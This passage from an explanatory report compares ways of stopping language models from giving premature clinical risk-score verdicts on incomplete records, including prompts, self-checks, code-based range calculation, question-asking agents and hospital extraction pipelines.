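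The warning is easy to add, but it made two of the eight models worse, so a developer could not rely on it without testing it on each model.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

For the self-check, the researchers showed each model the case and its own earlier answer in a new session and asked whether the answer was correct. They then counted only the answers the model had approved. If models could recognise their premature verdicts, the approved answers should have been more accurate than the full set.

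The models' approval of their own answers was not a reliable sign that the answers were correct. With the plain prompt, o3-pro approved 61 of its 64 answers to undeterminable cases, but only 23 of the 61 were correct. Two of the three answers it rejected were correct. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 14 of its 60 answers, and 12 of those were correct abstentions. Discarding the answers it rejected would have lowered its accuracy from 60% to 52%.

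Llama 4 Maverick rejected most of its own answers, including more than half of those on complete cases, where it was nearly always right. The other seven models together rejected 16% of their premature verdicts and 14% of their correct abstentions, so their approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right.

A self-check may fail because the model repeats the assumption it made before. Claude Opus 4.5's results also suggest that a model may treat "unable to determine" as a failure to answer. Even a successful self-check would need a second call to the model for every answer.

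### Spelling out the range check

The few-shot prompt describes the range procedure and includes three worked cases. In one, a 68-year-old woman has heart failure and an earlier stroke, but the description doesn't say whether she has three other conditions that count toward her CHA2DS2-VASc score. Her total is between 5 and 8, so she is above the threshold of 2 whether or not she has them.

With this prompt, the models answered 425 of 452 undeterminable cases correctly, compared with 236 with the step-by-step prompt. They also answered 399 of 428 incomplete but determinable cases correctly, up from 375. Both kinds of error fell, which is much better evidence against an inevitable trade-off between them than the mixed results of the warning.

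The improvement on determinable cases came mainly from GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, which had abstained too readily before. o3-pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which had been among the most accurate models on these cases, became less accurate. All eight models abstained slightly more often when the record was complete. Correct answers on complete cases fell from 446 to 433 out of 452, and Gemini 3 Pro went from a perfect score to four errors in 60.

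Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the record does not determine the verdict. If all other records are complete and every error counts equally, the gain of 42 percentage points on undeterminable cases outweighs the loss of 3 points on complete ones when more than about 6% of records are undeterminable.

Watanabe and colleagues do not consider the prompt a practical solution. They argue that writing it takes medical expertise, that such prompts are tied to particular scores, and that a layperson may not know which information a decision requires. This objection holds for a patient typing a question into a chatbot, but a developer could write the prompt once and include it in the instructions that a medical chatbot receives at the start of every conversation.

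The experiment is evidence against the second part of the objection. All three worked cases use CHA2DS2-VASc, which was not in the test, and the prompt doesn't give the items or threshold of the score being tested. Accuracy still rose on a set of 16 other scores, covering conditions from pneumonia to appendicitis. The models evidently applied the procedure to rules they had to recall. The researchers did not publish these results by score, so accuracy may have risen much less on some scores than on others.

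The reported accuracy covers only scores the model could already explain. For a less familiar score, a developer would have to add the items and points to the prompt. The models still gave 27 premature verdicts, seven of them from DeepSeek-V3.2. A patient who asks "Do I need blood thinners?" names no score, so the model would first have to identify that one applies.

The researchers' deeper objection is that worked cases do not "fundamentally address the reasoning limitation". This objection matters less to a hospital that uses a fixed set of scores than to someone who wants a model to notice missing information in any medical question.

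### Letting code give the verdict

A computer program can do the range check correctly every time. Vera Zúñiga built a system in which the language model only reads the note, and code does the rest. For example, the note for the 72-year-old woman with pneumonia might give her age, breathing rate and blood pressure but not mention confusion or urea.

1. The language model goes through the inputs of CURB-65 and marks each as present, absent or unknown. For every finding it reports, it gives the value and unit, the shortest exact quote that supports it, and a level of confidence. It should mark confusion and urea as unknown.
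2. Code searches the note for each quote. If the quote isn't there word for word, the input becomes unknown. Code also converts units and rejects implausible values.
3. Code works out every total still possible. The woman has 1 point for her age and 1 for her diastolic pressure, and the two unknown inputs could each add 1, so her total is 2, 3 or 4. Her pneumonia could be moderate or severe.
4. Because the category is open, code asks the clinician about an input that could change it, such as confusion. If she is confused, her total is at least 3, her pneumonia is severe, and the program stops without asking about urea. If she isn't, her total is 2 or 3, and the program asks about urea next.
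5. If the clinician doesn't know and no other question can settle the category, the program abstains. The study also tested a fallback that assigns the highest category still possible, which for this woman would be severe.

Requiring a quote makes it harder for the model to assume a normal value, because it must copy words from the note as evidence to mark confusion as absent. But the code checks only that the words appear in the note, not that they support the claim. The reading model, Claude Haiku 4.5, still occasionally marked an unmentioned input as absent.

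The table compares the program with two alternatives on the simulated patients. One asks about every missing input. The other is the Claude Opus 5.5 agent, which chose when to ask a question, run the calculator or give an answer.

| Measure | Asks about everything missing | Asks only what could matter | Claude Opus 5.5 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category, ideal clinician | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
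| Questions per patient, ideal clinician | 1.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Questions that could not change the category, ideal clinician | 48.1% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Answered too early, ideal clinician | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Correct category, unreliable clinician | 87.0% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| Answered too early, unreliable clinician | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% |

The program protected patients by keeping "unknown" as a separate value until the code had calculated the range. Code alone does not explain the program's accuracy, because the version that counted missing findings as normal used the same reading model and almost the same code, but its accuracy was only 91.2%.

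The program answers only when its calculated range leaves one category, so its rate of early answers is 0.0% by design. That rate was probably also calculated by taking the model's reading of the note as correct. If the model wrongly marks a finding as absent, the range can narrow to one category when the record leaves more than one possible, and the program will answer without indicating any uncertainty. In 5% to 7% of the published case reports, the correct category fell outside the calculated range, mostly because of errors in reading the inputs for HEART.

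A reading model does relatively little harm when it marks an absent finding as unknown. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that ran on a laptop, did this with 17% of the findings that the notes described as absent, so the program asked about them. This raised the number of questions from 0.92 to 1.23 per patient, but accuracy was 99.8%. Marking an unknown finding as absent is worse because it can lead to a wrong verdict, so a developer choosing a reading model should care more about that mistake than about overall accuracy.

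Vera Zúñiga also tried asking the clinician to confirm any reading that the model had little confidence in and that could affect the category. With a cut-off of 0.9, the program asked for 18 confirmations of Claude Haiku 4.5's readings across the 1,200 patients and caught nine errors. With a cut-off of 0.99, it caught 19 errors but asked for almost 1,000 confirmations. There were few errors to catch because the notes were clean, so a higher cut-off might be justified for real notes.

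The program's greatest drawback appears when nobody can supply the missing finding. With the unreliable clinician, accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, mostly because the program abstained. When it answered, it was right about 97% of the time. The higher-risk fallback put roughly one patient in ten in too high a category. That is safer than under-triage, but it leads to admissions and scans that some patients don't need.

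Someone also has to program each score and settle its ambiguities. Vera Zúñiga had to decide, for example, how to read the troponin bands in HEART and how to convert one measure of urea into another for CURB-65. This is a modest task for a hospital that uses the same scores every day, but the method doesn't help with questions that have no score.

### When the model chooses its own questions

The Claude Opus 5.5 agent had no code to restrain it, yet it did nearly as well as the program. With the ideal clinician, it answered too early in two or three of the 1,200 cases. Half of the cases were undeterminable from the note, so it answered about 0.4% of those too early. In ClinDet-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 with the step-by-step prompt gave premature verdicts on 37% of undeterminable cases.

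The newer model can't be credited with the whole difference, because the agent also had the list of inputs, a calculator and permission to ask. Running Claude Opus 5.5 on ClinDet-Bench would show how much the model has improved, and giving Claude Opus 4.5 the agent's tools would show how much they contribute.

In ClinDet-Bench, the only correct response to an undeterminable case is to abstain, which may look like a failure to help. An agent that is allowed to ask about the missing finding can then give a definite answer, so it can be both careful and useful. When the clinician was unreliable, asking did not always make a definite answer possible, and the agent answered early in 2.7% of all cases (about 5% of the undeterminable ones), up from 0.2% of all cases.

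Han, Young and colleagues (2026), in *PSEBench*, found a similar pattern in another task. They gave models a description of an accident or error in a hospital and asked whether Minnesota's rules required the hospital to report it. In 1,362 of the 5,074 cases, the researchers withheld facts needed to decide whether the event was reportable. The model could ask a second program for facts before answering. In another 257 cases, the facts were complete but the rules were unclear, so the right answer was "uncertain" and asking for more facts could not help. Two patient safety experts reviewed 30 cases of each kind and agreed that 29 of the incomplete cases and all 30 unclear ones could not be decided as written.

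The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100. A model scores highly only if it acts in most of the cases where it should and rarely acts in the others.

| Model | Asking when facts were missing | Answering "uncertain" when the rules were unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.2 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.4 | 57.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 12.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
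| Qwen3-235B | 54.7 | 18.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.5 | 10.0 |

Every model in the table was allowed to ask, but several did so unreliably, so permission alone is not enough. All of them scored lower when the only correct response was to leave the question open. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.5 and largest for its predecessor GPT-5, which suggests newer models may be improving at this. The size of each gap is only a rough guide, because the two columns come from different kinds of case and the unclear ones are much rarer.

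An agent that asks well is also easier to extend than a coded program, because it can read a new score's rules. On a set of deliberately messy notes, the Claude Opus 5.5 agent was more accurate than Vera Zúñiga's program, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 to read them (99.8% versus 98.6%). However, the agent needs a large model at every step, and nobody can inspect in advance the rule it uses to decide when to stop asking.

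### Extraction and fixed calculation on real records

The simulated notes don't show whether dividing the work between model and code also works on hospital documents. Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) tested this at a heart centre in Berlin in *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, using the records of 179 patients with atrial fibrillation and 76 with a severely narrowed aortic valve. Six language models calculated CHA2DS2-VASc, HAS-BLED and EuroSCORE II, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery.

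The researchers compared three set-ups. In the first, the model read the documents and gave the score itself. In the second, it extracted each item using passages retrieved from the medical literature, and code calculated the score. In the third, which they call the pipeline, specialists wrote detailed instructions for extracting each item, and code again calculated the score. Two cardiologists provided the reference answers, and a third settled disagreements.

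Krippendorff's α measures agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The pipeline's α was 0.78 on average, compared with 0.39 for the models with retrieved passages, 0.32 for the models alone and 0.31 for the scores the treating doctors wrote down.

The specialists' instructions contributed more than fixed calculation to the pipeline's success on the simpler scores. The set-up with retrieved passages used the same calculation, yet it did no better than the models alone on CHA2DS2-VASc and HAS-BLED. The models could already add up points, and more than 97% of their CHA2DS2-VASc totals matched the items they had listed. Their mistakes were in deciding which items applied. In HAS-BLED, high blood pressure counts only if the systolic pressure is above 160, but models often gave the point to patients whose pressure was well controlled. The specialists' instructions corrected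 such errors.

Code made a greater difference for complicated formulas. For EuroSCORE II, five of the six models gave totals that matched their own items at most 16% of the time. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* tested eleven models on invented patients, with similar results. The models extracted risk factors almost perfectly but were only moderately good at assigning the final risk category, and recalculating the score in code improved every model's agreement.

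The study by Roeschl and colleagues does not show that the Berlin pipeline avoids unsupported verdicts. They told the cardiologists who set the reference answers to assume that missing laboratory values were normal. If a discharge letter omits a liver test that HAS-BLED requires, the reference score counts the liver as healthy, and a system that makes the same assumption appears correct. The researchers also excluded instances with missing data from the agreement figures. The article's main text does not specify how the pipeline's code handles a missing input.

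For some missing findings, the pipeline uses other evidence in the record. If a letter didn't mention diabetes, the instructions directed the model to infer whether the patient had it from the latest HbA1c result. Unlike normal-value imputation, this method uses the patient's own data and can indicate disease as well as health. It only works when the record contains a related finding.

The treating doctors' low agreement also matters because ClinDet-Bench had no human comparison. Their scores tended to be too low, as they would be if the doctors had assumed that missing findings were normal, but the study doesn't show that they did. Roeschl and colleagues suggest that some doctors misremembered the definitions or copied an old score. The doctors were also working under ordinary time pressure, while the cardiologists who set the reference answers had a standard form with all the definitions.

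Writing the instructions took considerable clinical expertise, and the researchers warn that the instructions may fit one hospital's habits too closely. To protect against assumed values, a hospital would also have to add a separate value for "unknown" and a calculation of the possible range, as in Vera Zúñiga's program.

### Questions that have no score

Most medical questions have no points from which to calculate a range, so a system needs another way to determine which missing facts matter. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) uses a knowledge graph, a network of linked medical facts built for a particular task. The system matches the user's question to the answers that the graph supports, finds the unknown fact that would best distinguish between them, and asks the user about it before a language model writes the reply.

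This resembles Vera Zúñiga's program, but with the remaining answers instead of the possible totals. The protection is weaker, though, because a knowledge graph may omit a relevant input, while a score's rules list them all. The researchers report controlled evidence from two health-related tasks and call for tests with real users and clinician-reviewed data. Someone would also have to build and maintain a graph for each new kind of question.

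Training could in principle help with questions for which nobody has written a score, a graph or a worked case, but Watanabe and colleagues did not test training. Developers would need examples where missing information matters and examples where it doesn't, because a model trained only on the first kind could learn to abstain whenever a record has a gap. Clinical scores would be a convenient source, since code can generate both kinds and check the answers. It is unknown whether a model trained on them would also notice a missing fact in an ordinary medical question.
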